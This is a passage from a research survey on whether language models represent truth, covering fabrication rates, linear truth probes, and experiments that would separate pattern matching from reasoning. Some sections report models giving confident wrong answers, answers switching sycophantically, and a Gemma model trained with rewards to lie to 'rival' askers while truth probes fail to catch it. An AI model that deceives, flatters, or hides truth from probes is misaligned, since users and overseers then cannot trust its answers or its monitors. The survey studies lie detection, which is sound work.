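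Detection probably got worse partly because of which errors remained. Reasoning cut Llama's error rate from 9.5% to 2.3%, and it may have corrected the errors that were easiest to detect. A user could therefore encounter fewer undetected errors, even with a weaker detector. Cheng and colleagues also found that detection methods based on resampling declined less than those that read the model's internal activity or ask it how certain it is.

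Reasoning first helps a model detect errors when it checks a finished sentence. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had models rewrite true sentences and then change one detail to make them false, such as by turning a Scottish musician into an Irish one. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of its false sentences when it had to judge them immediately and 58.2% when it reasoned about each one first. GPT-4 Turbo improved by almost the same amount, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 52.4% to 68.5%.

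Some of the improvement came from flagging more sentences, both true and false. The published precision figures imply that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged about 4% of true sentences without reasoning and about 11% with it. Overall accuracy still rose from 59.0% to 73.5%, so most of the gain was real. The models did better on popular subjects, as we would expect if reasoning helps by letting the model write out stored facts and compare them with the claim.

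All three models are old, and the sentences contained errors that the models had been told to make. To test whether the models would also make these errors without being told to, Kadotani and colleagues blanked out the changed detail and had the model fill it in. Only 3.17% of the completions matched the false detail, although that was above the 0.775% expected by chance. The result is therefore better evidence about how models check other people's mistakes than about how they catch their own.

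### Fabrication rates in 2026

Published fabrication rates vary widely because they measure different things. Aigazine, an online magazine, reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of the claims in the model's responses were wrong, and 5.8% of the responses contained at least one major error.

An independent test called AA-Omniscience produces much higher numbers. The newsletter karozieminski gives rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all models from the first half of 2026. Each rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, got 34 wrong and declined 6 would have a rate of 85%, although only about a third of its responses were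 false.

The GPT-5.5 and Claude figures come from settings that allow a great deal of reasoning, so extensive reasoning doesn't make a model decline when it should. The large difference between the two suggests that training matters more here than the amount of reasoning. Neither figure isolates the effect of reasoning, which would require running each model with reasoning switched off.

Some models decline to answer very often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered "unsure" to 55.2% of a deliberately obscure set of questions in 12 languages and got 12.1% wrong. That would be a hallucination rate of about 18% by the AA-Omniscience method, though the questions were different. The model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly.

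Results for later Claude models are mixed. In June 2026, Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 5 fabricated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. In July, it reported a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, much like the models tested in AbstentionBench.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions answered without access to documents. The newer model declined less often and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Whether it is more truthful depends on how heavily wrong answers count against right ones.

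## Whether a truth signal learned on factual questions carries over to multi-step reasoning

A probe that identifies true statements about cities may detect a general truth signal, or only something that accompanies recalled facts. Researchers can test this by applying the probe to other kinds of statements without retraining it. If the signal is general, the probe should also identify correct sums, and it should classify as true the statement that Obama's birth state joined the Union in 1959, and as false the same statement with 1818. If the signal comes from comparing a statement with a stored fact, as in the mechanism Ravfogel and colleagues worked out, the probe should fail when the model has to derive the answer first.

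### From one fact to counting and sums

Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks that need more and more steps:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." |
| One fact, negated | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Counting over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." |
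| Counting over five cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." |
| Two counts over six cities | Two of these six cities are in Germany and one is in Greece. |
| One-step sum | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two-step sum | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three-step sum | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

The false sums were off by at most 10, so a rough estimate wouldn't be enough to spot them. For each task, the researchers trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

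Probes for the first four tasks became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. Probes for sums and longer lists reached their best scores in much later layers. This fits the idea that the model looks up facts first and needs more layers to compute with them.

In layers 4 to 10, however, the probe for single facts was almost perfect on single facts but ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues had explained such failures with two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction dominates in early layers, that the two are about equally strong at layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues took their measurements, and that the general direction dominates after that. The two-direction account therefore describes one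 stage of the model's processing, and a study that measures only one layer could support either side of the debate, depending on the layer.

At layer 25, the single-fact probe transferred well to negated and paired facts but poorly to lists of five or six cities. Training on a harder task didn't solve this. The probe for two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists, where a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. One way to express this is as a share of what the dedicated probe achieves above chance:

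(transfer score − 0.5) / (dedicated score − 0.5)

Here the ratio is 0.07 / 0.32, or about 22%. The hidden states contained usable information about the longer lists, and the two-city probe missed most of it.

The model can solve the two-city task by checking two facts, without counting, because "exactly 2" is true of a two-city list whenever both cities are in the country. When the researchers trained and tested probes on lists of the same length, scores fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with five, and nearly all of the decline came with the third city. This suggests that counting matters more than sentence length. But a probe could still score 0.82 without an exact count, because a rough impression that several of the cities are German would be enough to reject "exactly 1".

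Probes trained on shorter sums also seem to carry over poorly to longer ones. The probe for one-step sums did worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step ones, and the probe for two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. But when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct, even a probe trained on three-step sums scored only 0.59 on them, so there was hardly any linear signal for a probe trained on shorter sums to detect.

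This result may reflect the models' ability to do arithmetic more than how they represent truth. The model reads each sum once and can't write out its working. If it hasn't calculated that the left-hand side equals 13, it has nothing to compare the claimed result with. Poulis and colleagues didn't check the models' outputs, so we don't know whether the models could judge these sums at all.

### Transfer from sums to facts

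One result from the same experiments favours a shared truth signal. The probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three retrieval tasks. Its training data contained only numbers and arithmetic symbols, so it can't have learned how strongly "Paris" is associated with "France". This is better evidence of a shared signal than transfer from one factual topic to another.

A model may have memorised many sums of two numbers below 100, in which case both tasks involve recall. Two-step sums are much less likely to be memorised, and the probe trained on them transferred only weakly to facts.

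Transfer improved when the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before the statement and ended with "Answer:". Probes trained on two-step sums then averaged 0.96 on the retrieval tasks, and those trained on one-step sums reached 1.0. Other wordings of the question produced similar directions and results. Adding random words or telling the model to read the sentence did not improve transfer in this way. When the prompt included the question but not the final "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those found without the question.

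A natural explanation is that the probe detects the verdict the model is about to output at "Answer:". A verdict that covers both sums and cities is fairly general, so this is still evidence that the signal is more than a trace of stored associations. But the verdict on a sum can be no more accurate than the model's arithmetic, which may be why the signal fades as the sums get longer.

The evidence comes from four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights, none trained to reason at length. In all four, transfer to the harder counting tasks was poor. In the Gemma models, asking a question improved transfer to simple facts mainly from counting, not from sums. Poulis and colleagues used only linear probes on the last token, so they may have missed signals stored in other ways. They also couldn't fully separate the effects of difficulty and length, because harder statements are longer.

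### Probes for the model's own answers

The researchers supplied the statements about cities and sums. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) instead had models answer questions and trained probes to predict which answers were right. They used seven datasets: general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), questions about short passages (SQuAD), biology questions (BioASQ), simple maths problems (SVAMP) and more complex maths problems (GSM8K).

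In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred well among the three general-knowledge datasets, but less well between those and the mathematics or biology datasets. We would expect the mathematics result if the signal in the factual datasets were specific to retrieval. Biology questions also mostly ask for facts, though, so the results don't divide neatly between recall and reasoning. When the researchers plotted the hidden states, most datasets formed their own clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the difference between datasets.

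Answer-correctness probes can also score well by learning which questions are hard, much like the shortcuts that Seo and colleagues described. The signs of difficulty vary between datasets. A hard trivia question may contain an obscure name, while a hard maths problem may contain a long list of quantities. A probe that had learned to detect obscure names would fail on mathematics even if the model also had a general signal for truth.

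Azizian and colleagues tried several ways to make the probes transfer. They trained one probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, but scores dropped substantially across the datasets. They also searched for a weighted combination of the other six probes that would work on the seventh dataset, but it did worse than a probe dedicated to that dataset. A more complex detector with 16 small networks did no better than the linear probe trained on the same six datasets. But when they added the seventh dataset to the training data, a single linear probe came close to the dedicated ones.

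Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found that the truth signal can also differ between factual tasks. For each of 50 questions, they took the model's hidden state after the correct answer and subtracted the average of its hidden states after the wrong answers. They averaged these 50 differences to get a direction, then scored new answers by how far along it their hidden states lay. They compared directions from ARC-Challenge, biology questions in MMLU, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to attract false answers. In three of the five models they tested, all three directions were nearly at right angles to one another.

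The ARC direction transferred unevenly. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 4.8 percentage points over choosing the model's most probable answer, while the TruthfulQA direction improved it by 41.5 points. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, the ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points in the three small models.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failures to the right angles, but that doesn't explain why the ARC direction improved accuracy on biology by 20.4 points in the same Qwen model, where those two directions were also nearly at right angles. The format of an answer also mattered. When a model wrote free-form answers to TriviaQA questions, using the ARC direction to choose among five of them changed accuracy from 36.0% to 35.3%, although perfect choices would have given 46.7%. None of the tasks was mathematical,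 so a probe's poor transfer to a task doesn't by itself show that the task requires multi-step reasoning.

### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had much better results with Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on true and false claims of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

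The logical items are single statements, so the transfer to logic doesn't settle whether the signal carries over to multi-step reasoning. One item is "99 < 100", and another is the rule that if a = b and b = c, then a = c. A model may recognise such a rule from textbooks. It doesn't have to apply the rule to a new case and use the result in a further step, as the Hawaii question requires.

The probes did fail on two other datasets, scoring about 0.55 on both. In the first, the model answered a science or maths question alone, and then again after a user with impressive credentials had endorsed an answer. The researchers counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. That label is debatable, because a model that defers to a professor of physics may have changed its assessment. If so, the model does not treat the new answer as false, and a probe should not flag it.

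In the second dataset, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because saying them broke the instruction. A probe that tracked literal truth should score near 0 with these labels. The probes scored near 0.5, so they did not consistently follow either the truth of the statements or the instruction.

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They conclude that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work for a single kind of truth to ones that work for all kinds. If so, a probe trained on one kind of statement finds a mixture of specific and general directions, and may fail on other kinds even though a general direction exists.

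The general direction had little effect on the model's behavior. Using about 1,000 factual questions, the researchers added truth directions to the activity of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how strongly it preferred the right answer to a wrong one of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio was multiplied by about 1.05 and 0.93, respectively. Both effects are small, but if the model used the general direction to keep its answers true, adding it should have strengthened the preference for right answers.

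### Why joint training succeeds where transfer fails

Azizian and colleagues and Ying and colleagues draw nearly opposite conclusions, yet their results are compatible. The difference lies mostly in whether the training data included the task on which they tested the probe. Take a toy model whose hidden states have two numbers, where the first separates true from false facts and the second separates correct from incorrect sums:

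| Statement | Hidden state | Score from a probe trained on facts, w = (1, 0) | Score from a probe trained on both, w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False fact | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Correct sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect sum | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

The probe trained on facts gives every sum the same score, so its AUROC on sums is 0.5. This toy model has no shared signal for truth, but the probe trained on both tasks still gets a perfect AUROC on each by adding up two separate signals.

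Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the weights of their separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on everything. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output, which would help explain why the general direction steers the model poorly. But such a sum can't explain the good transfer among their five kinds of truth, because they tested those probes on kinds of statement left out of training.

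Training a probe on many tasks together shows that one probe can serve them all, which is useful for building a detector. But only a test on a reasoning task left out of training shows whether what the probe learned from facts also applies to reasoning.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that probes generalise better across tasks when their training data are more diverse. Ying and colleagues summarise its results by saying that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new data, while those trained on more than 40 transferred robustly. The six training datasets that Azizian's group used may therefore have been too few. But with 40 datasets, one is more likely to resemble the task left out for testing, so the test may be easier than it seems. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* also reports that, with diverse training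 data, fine-tuning the model generalised considerably better than probing. A single linear direction may miss information that a model can learn to use, although fine-tuning could also create a signal that wasn't there before.

Differences in the labels explain more of the disagreement. Probes transferred best when researchers supplied the statements, as in the five kinds of truth and the simplest tasks about cities and sums. They transferred worse when they had to predict whether a model's own answers were right, where difficulty and answer format also affect the hidden states. A fair comparison between facts and reasoning would need the same kind of label for both.

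### Why right angles can mislead

Comparing the angles between directions has made the signals look more separate than they are. Suppose two probes have the weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their cosine similarity is −0.98, so they point in almost opposite directions. But if the second number in the hidden state never changes, the two probes rank every statement identically. Real hidden states also vary little in most directions. In Llama 3.3 70B they contain 8,192 numbers, but most of the variation in the data Ying and colleagues studied lies along fewer than 100 directions.

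They therefore used a measure that gives more weight to directions in which the hidden states vary:

similarity = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √((w₁ᵀ Σ w₁)(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. The measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

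The formula explains less than it appears to, because it gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a dedicated probe ranks the test statements almost perfectly and another probe's scores correlate strongly with it, the second probe must do well too. The measure is still a useful correction to arguments based on angles. It may also explain how the ARC direction could help with biology questions even though it is nearly at right angles to the biology direction.

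### Errors in longer answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that a signal learned from facts carries over to mathematics, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and marked those it couldn't support. A linear probe learned to predict the marks from the hidden state at each token, so it could flag a false detail as the model wrote it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87 for long answers, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy.

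Obeso and colleagues report that their probes, trained only on fabricated details, also detected incorrect answers in mathematical reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the isolation of mathematics in the seven-dataset study, but the two studies differ in several ways that could have helped. Obeso's group used a much larger model and more varied text, including biographies, medical and scientific topics, and court cases. Their probe also read every token instead of one position at the end.

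The probe's success in both domains may come from detecting uncertainty rather than truth. A made-up date and a wrong result may both follow a point where the model had several candidates and no good reason to prefer one. A probe that detected this uncertainty would catch many errors in both domains but miss those the model made with confidence. However, a probe attached to one model could also detect fabrications in text written by another. That probe had no access to the writer's hidden states, so it can't have been detecting only the writer's uncertainty, but it may have been detecting how improbable the text was under the model that read it.

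The labels are also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 details. In a test with planted errors, Claude wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

### Probes on a chain of thought

A model that writes out its working does not have to complete all the steps in a single forward pass. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models that reason at length and often reach several provisional answers before the final one. They split each chain of thought at words such as "wait" and "double-check", labelled each provisional answer as right or wrong, and trained probes to predict these labels from the last hidden state of each part. Many of the best probes were linear.

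These are the AUROCs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain maths problems, with AIME the hardest, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

A probe trained on AIME itself scored about 0.80, so probes can read correctness from hidden states even on multi-step problems, provided the model has written down its intermediate results.

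Zhang and colleagues conclude that probes don't transfer reliably between mathematics and logic, but their scores can be read more favourably. The MATH probe scored only 0.63 on logic, but a probe trained on logic scored only 0.67, so the MATH probe kept about three-quarters of that probe's advantage over chance. The logic probe did better on all three maths datasets than on the logic dataset. Its calibration transferred badly, though. It ranked maths answers fairly well, but its probabilities were too far from how often the answers were correct to use directly.

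Some of this signal may reflect how hard the problem is. The probe for MATH could predict whether the model's next provisional answer would be right long before the model wrote it. A tenth of the way through the reasoning leading to that answer, the probe's accuracy was already within about 14% of its peak of 79%. But accuracy rose again close to the answer, which suggests that the probe also used information about the result itself.

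A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at such length, did much worse on MATH. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens the signal. These chains often include checks and corrections, so a model learning to predict them would benefit from tracking whether its latest result is right. However, the study included no factual datasets, so good transfer between kinds of reasoning doesn't show that a probe trained on recalled facts would work on reasoning.

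### Combining internal signals with checks of the written steps

A probe trained on facts and a check of the reasoning can catch different errors. Suppose a model is asked when Obama's birth state joined the Union, and it writes that he was born in Illinois, that Illinois joined in 1818, and that the answer is therefore 1818. The inference is valid, so a check of the steps alone would accept it, but the probe might detect the false birthplace. If the model instead gave the right state and year but subtracted wrongly to find how long ago the state joined, the probe might miss the error.

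Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency*, built a hallucination detector that uses both a model's hidden states and its written reasoning. The model answers each question once directly and once with a chain of thought, and also tries to reconstruct the original question from the direct answer. A small network looks for conflicts by comparing hidden states from the question and the answer with a step-by-step representation of the written reasoning.

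For Qwen 2.5 7B, these are the AUROCs of the combined detector and three earlier ones:

| Detector | What it uses | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | hidden states | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| HaloScope | hidden states | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| V-STaR | written reasoning | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Combined | both | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

According to Song and colleagues, internal signals are good at catching factual errors but ineffective in mathematics, while checks of written reasoning show the opposite pattern. HaloScope and V-STaR roughly fit this description, though HaloScope's score of 0.70 on GSM8K is well above chance. SAPLMA, the detector from Azaria and Mitchell, doesn't fit it, because it did about equally badly on facts and mathematics. The combined detector beat the best earlier method by 3 to 5 points on each dataset. The gain is modest for a system that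 needs three responses per question, but it suggests that hidden states and written steps contain partly different information about errors.

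## Which experiments would separate the two accounts

True statements are usually also familiar and likely, so most results so far fit both accounts. To separate the accounts, an experiment must test cases where their predictions differ. In the table, "pattern matching" means that models retrieve stored associations and that truth detectors respond to familiarity, while "truth and reasoning" means that models represent truth and derive answers they have not stored.

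| Point of dispute | Pattern matching predicts | Truth and reasoning predict | Observed so far | What would count against each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling true from false when familiarity gives no clue | Near-chance judgements | Accurate judgements | Cheang and colleagues' detectors did much worse on errors with strong associations | Pattern matching: accuracy well above chance. Truth: chance accuracy on facts the model knows |
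| Unfamiliar wording | The truth signal fades | The signal survives if the model understands the sentence | Haller and colleagues saw it fade in Llama models but hardly at all in Gemma 3 4B | Pattern matching: a steady signal in rare wording. Truth: fading in sentences the model can paraphrase |
| Combining facts learned separately | Success only where training text links the question to the answer | Success on new combinations | Chance with two invented facts, some success with one | Pattern matching: success on combinations absent from training. Reasoning: failure even when the model stores both facts in a usable form |
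| Whether the model uses its truth signal | Removing the signal changes little, or only refusals | Answers, refusals and inferences all change | Uneven effects, usually on one output at a time | Pattern matching: all three change together. Truth: none changes |
| From single facts to multi-step problems | A probe trained on facts fails once the model must derive the answer | The probe works on whatever the model can solve | Poulis and colleagues' probes transferred well from simple sums to facts, but poorly to long lists | Pattern matching: good transfer to solved problems. Truth: poor transfer to them |

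The rows are partly independent. A model could represent truth well and still be bad at combining facts.

### True and false statements that are equally likely

Likelihood alone is a fairly good guide to truth. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested several scores on true and false statements in eight languages. Ranking statements by the probability the model assigned them gave an AUROC of 0.73 in English but only 0.55 in Hindi. Models' classifications may also depend on frequency. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) reports that the more frequent a statement seemed, the more likely models were to classify it as not false, although this came from an exploratory analysis of misinformation phrased with uncertainty.

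A fair test would therefore control for likelihood:

1. Write pairs of statements that differ in one word, such as "Obama was born in Honolulu" and "Obama was born in Chicago". *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses pairs like this and keeps both sentences affirmative, because negation changes the hidden state in its own way.
2. Keep only facts that the model reliably supplies when asked in other words.
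3. Measure how probable the model finds each sentence. Where the training data are public, also count how often the two names appear together.
4. Sort the pairs into those where likelihood favours the true statement, those where it favours the false one, and those where it favours neither. Balance the three sets for topic and for how well known the names are.
5. Show the model one statement at a time, each in a fresh context, and ask whether it is true.

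Suppose the model judges 95% of statements correctly where likelihood favours the truth, and 60% where it favours the falsehood. (These numbers are invented.) Let T be the share of judgements that track truth, and L the share of the remaining judgements that side with likelihood. Then

T + (1 − T)L = 0.95

T + (1 − T)(1 − L) = 0.60

Adding the two equations gives 1 + T = 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55, so T = 0.55 and L is about 0.89. About 55% of judgements therefore track truth. If a model followed only likelihood, T would be zero and the two accuracies would add up to 100%, for example 90% and 10%.

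The calculation assumes that T and L are the same in both sets, so whether a judgement tracks truth must not depend on which statement likelihood favours. That could easily be wrong, because the model may have stored facts less firmly where likelihood favours the false statement. If L were 0.8, and T were 0.75 in the first set and 0.50 in the second, the accuracies would again be 95% and 60%. The pairs where likelihood favours neither statement provide a rough check. Under the original assumption, accuracy on those pairs should be 0.55 + 0.45/2, or 77.5%, and a very different result would show that the assumption is wrong.

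Even a well-measured T might reflect a subtler pattern than likelihood, such as how many different kinds of source repeat a claim or how widely people believe it. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction separating falsehoods people once believed from other falsehoods was nearly at right angles to their truth direction. This suggests that the signals for popular belief and truth differ, although right angles between directions can be misleading evidence of that.

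The closest test so far is in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed models a series of wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer to the next question more likely than the right one. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs of probes from earlier work ranged from 0.40 to 1.00. Two probes trained on plain factual statements scored 0.98 and 1.00, so they weren't just following likelihood. But the prompt changed only how likely the answers were in that context, not how often they had appeared in the training text, so a probe that responded to long-term familiarity could still have passed. The test also didn't cover the models' own judgements.

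Srey and colleagues compare each statement with itself, so they don't need matched pairs. They measure its likelihood after a prompt that describes factual statements and after one that describes false statements, then subtract the logarithms. Rare words lower both likelihoods, so much of their effect cancels. In English, this raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.78. The gain is small, but true statements still tend to score higher with much of the effect of wording removed.

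### New facts taught separately

Researchers can invent two related facts, teach them in separate documents, check that the model has learned both, and then ask a question that combines them. When Balesni and colleagues did this, their models scored no better than chance when they answered without writing out their reasoning, even though the training included 30 paraphrases of each question and answer.

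They also looked for partial success that accuracy might miss. In the two models where they could measure it, the right answer to a question was about as improbable as an answer shuffled in from another question, so the models had apparently made no progress towards the right answer.

This failure could mean that the model can't combine facts, which would count against reasoning, or that brief extra training stores new facts in a form the model can state but not use. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested the second explanation. After learning that a person had become a citizen of Japan, a model could name her new country but often gave the head of state of her old one. At the phrase "the country she is a citizen of", the model's hidden state was still about as far from its normal representation of "Japan" as before training.

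Shi then replaced that hidden state with the one the model forms when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised accuracy on one set of two-step questions from at most 28% to about 55%. Inserting the state for an unrelated entity or for the old one gave at most 20%. The model could take the second step once it had a usable intermediate result.

Shi also changed how the model learns new facts, by adding a penalty to ordinary training:

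‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the hidden state at the end of a description such as "the bridge where Zara works", and e is the hidden state when the original model reads the name of that bridge. The penalty is zero when the two are identical. On questions Balesni and colleagues designed to combine an invented fact with a real one, Llama 3 8B improved from 17% to 49%, although the training included no two-step questions. It scored 67% when the question named the real entity.

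This result seriously challenges the view that the earlier failures prove models can't reason. However, the penalty trains the model to produce the intermediate result exactly where the second step needs it. The experiment shows what a model can do with a well-stored fact, but is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training stores facts that well. A good version of this design would include Shi's replacement as a control. If the replacement corrects the answer, the problem is how the model stored the first fact. If the model still fails, even though it can answer when the question names the entity, that is evidence against reasoning.

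### A training corpus that researchers know completely

Even when researchers give a model invented facts, it has already read a huge amount of unknown text. That text may contain the test questions or, as Nwadike and colleagues warn, so many similar ones that the model no longer needs to reason. Researchers can rule out both by training a model from scratch on a corpus they wrote.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,000 invented entities, 200 relations, and 20 facts about each entity, or 40,000 facts in all. The training data includes every fact individually, but its two-step questions draw on only 38,000 of them. The test questions involve the other 2,000. A model should be able to answer these only if it has learned a general procedure for combining facts, rather than particular combinations.

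Zhang and colleagues used a similar corpus and found that the model succeeded only when the second fact had already appeared as a second step in training. They also replaced the intermediate entity's hidden state at different points throughout training. Early on, even a replacement state for the same entity usually made the answer wrong. Same-entity replacements began to preserve the correct answer at about the same time as the model began to answer new questions, which suggests that the new answers depended on a shared representation of the entity. Replacing the state with random noise made the answers worse, so the model was using the state.

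These experiments test reasoning but not truthfulness. Researchers could test both by including falsehoods in the corpus. For example, two separate facts could imply that someone's home state joined the Union in 1959, while ten other texts state directly that it joined in 1818. A model that follows frequency will give 1818, while one that derives the answer will give 1959. Varying the number of false texts would show how many it takes to override the derivation. A truth probe trained on other facts could also show which year the model represents as true. Du and colleagues' small model computed correct sums and then replaced them with memorised errors, which suggests that derivation and memorisation might compete inside a single model.

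### When truth and the prescribed answer share a label

The remaining designs depend on first finding a truth signal, and a probe can find something else while scoring perfectly on its training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, which is 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival:

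| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

In the ally rows, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained only on allies gets the same labels whether the researcher wants to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In the rival rows, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer always add up to 1.

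Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, meaning it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the labels. Because the prompt assigned new letters to 0 and 1 each time, a probe couldn't succeed by reading which letter the model was about to output.

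Factual probes can also mistake something else for truth. If a model answers every training question correctly, "true", "what the model will say" and "what the user asked for" all have the same labels. Von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from obedience by asking questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and requesting the answer in square brackets, then putting the correct answer in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. The two probes trained on plain factual statements, which had distinguished truth from likelihood so well, scored only 0.07 and 0.11 on this test.

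The researchers then trained a new probe on data that also included cases where the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer. It scored 1.000, which is unsurprising because its training data contained a similar conflict. Its score of 0.976 on a test less similar to its training data is more impressive. In that test, prompts told the model to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and the probe had to distinguish true answers from the character's false ones.

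### Removing the truth signal

A probe with well-chosen training data makes it possible to test whether the model uses what the probe detects:

1. Scale the probe's direction to length 1 and call it u. Remove it from the hidden state with h′ = h − (h · u)u. For h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4).
2. Train a new probe on the changed hidden states. If it can still detect truth, remove its direction too, and repeat until no probe succeeds.
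3. Compare the model's output before and after on the same prompts. Measure its answers to factual questions, its refusals when it lacks a fact, and its inferences, such as whether it concludes from Obama's birth in Honolulu that he wasn't born in Chicago.
4. Repeat the test with random directions and with a direction for familiar names, and check that the model can still write grammatical text.

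If the model relies on a general truth signal, all three outputs should get worse. If only refusals change, the direction probably represents familiarity. If nothing changes, the signal may be a by-product, although the model could have a second copy of it that the probes missed.

Jayabahu's results show why none of these steps should be skipped. In some experiments, the bit was still readable after Jayabahu removed a direction, so the removal was incomplete. Adding the direction from the more accurate probe also had surprisingly little effect. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In Qwen 2.5 14B, a much stronger push made 57% of answers to rivals truthful when the bit was 1. But the push was the same on every prompt, so it may just have favoured the answer "1".

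A difference in refusals between two sets of questions may reflect only which questions are easier. The research group EleutherAI took 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B had always answered correctly in earlier trials and half of which it had always got wrong. The group showed other models each question followed by the same reply, that the speaker didn't know the answer. These models could partly tell which denials were false, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by checking whether they knew the answers themselves. Comparing refusals to the same question under different conditions keeps difficulty constant.

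Researchers could also change one fact instead of removing the whole signal. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares false facts learned in training with false facts supplied in a prompt. When another prompt encouraged the models to scrutinise their beliefs, truth-probe readings fell more for the facts supplied in a prompt. If a model's answers, refusals and inferences all followed an implanted fact, and stopped following it after researchers removed the truth signal, that would be strong evidence that the model uses the signal.

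### Harder problems of the same length

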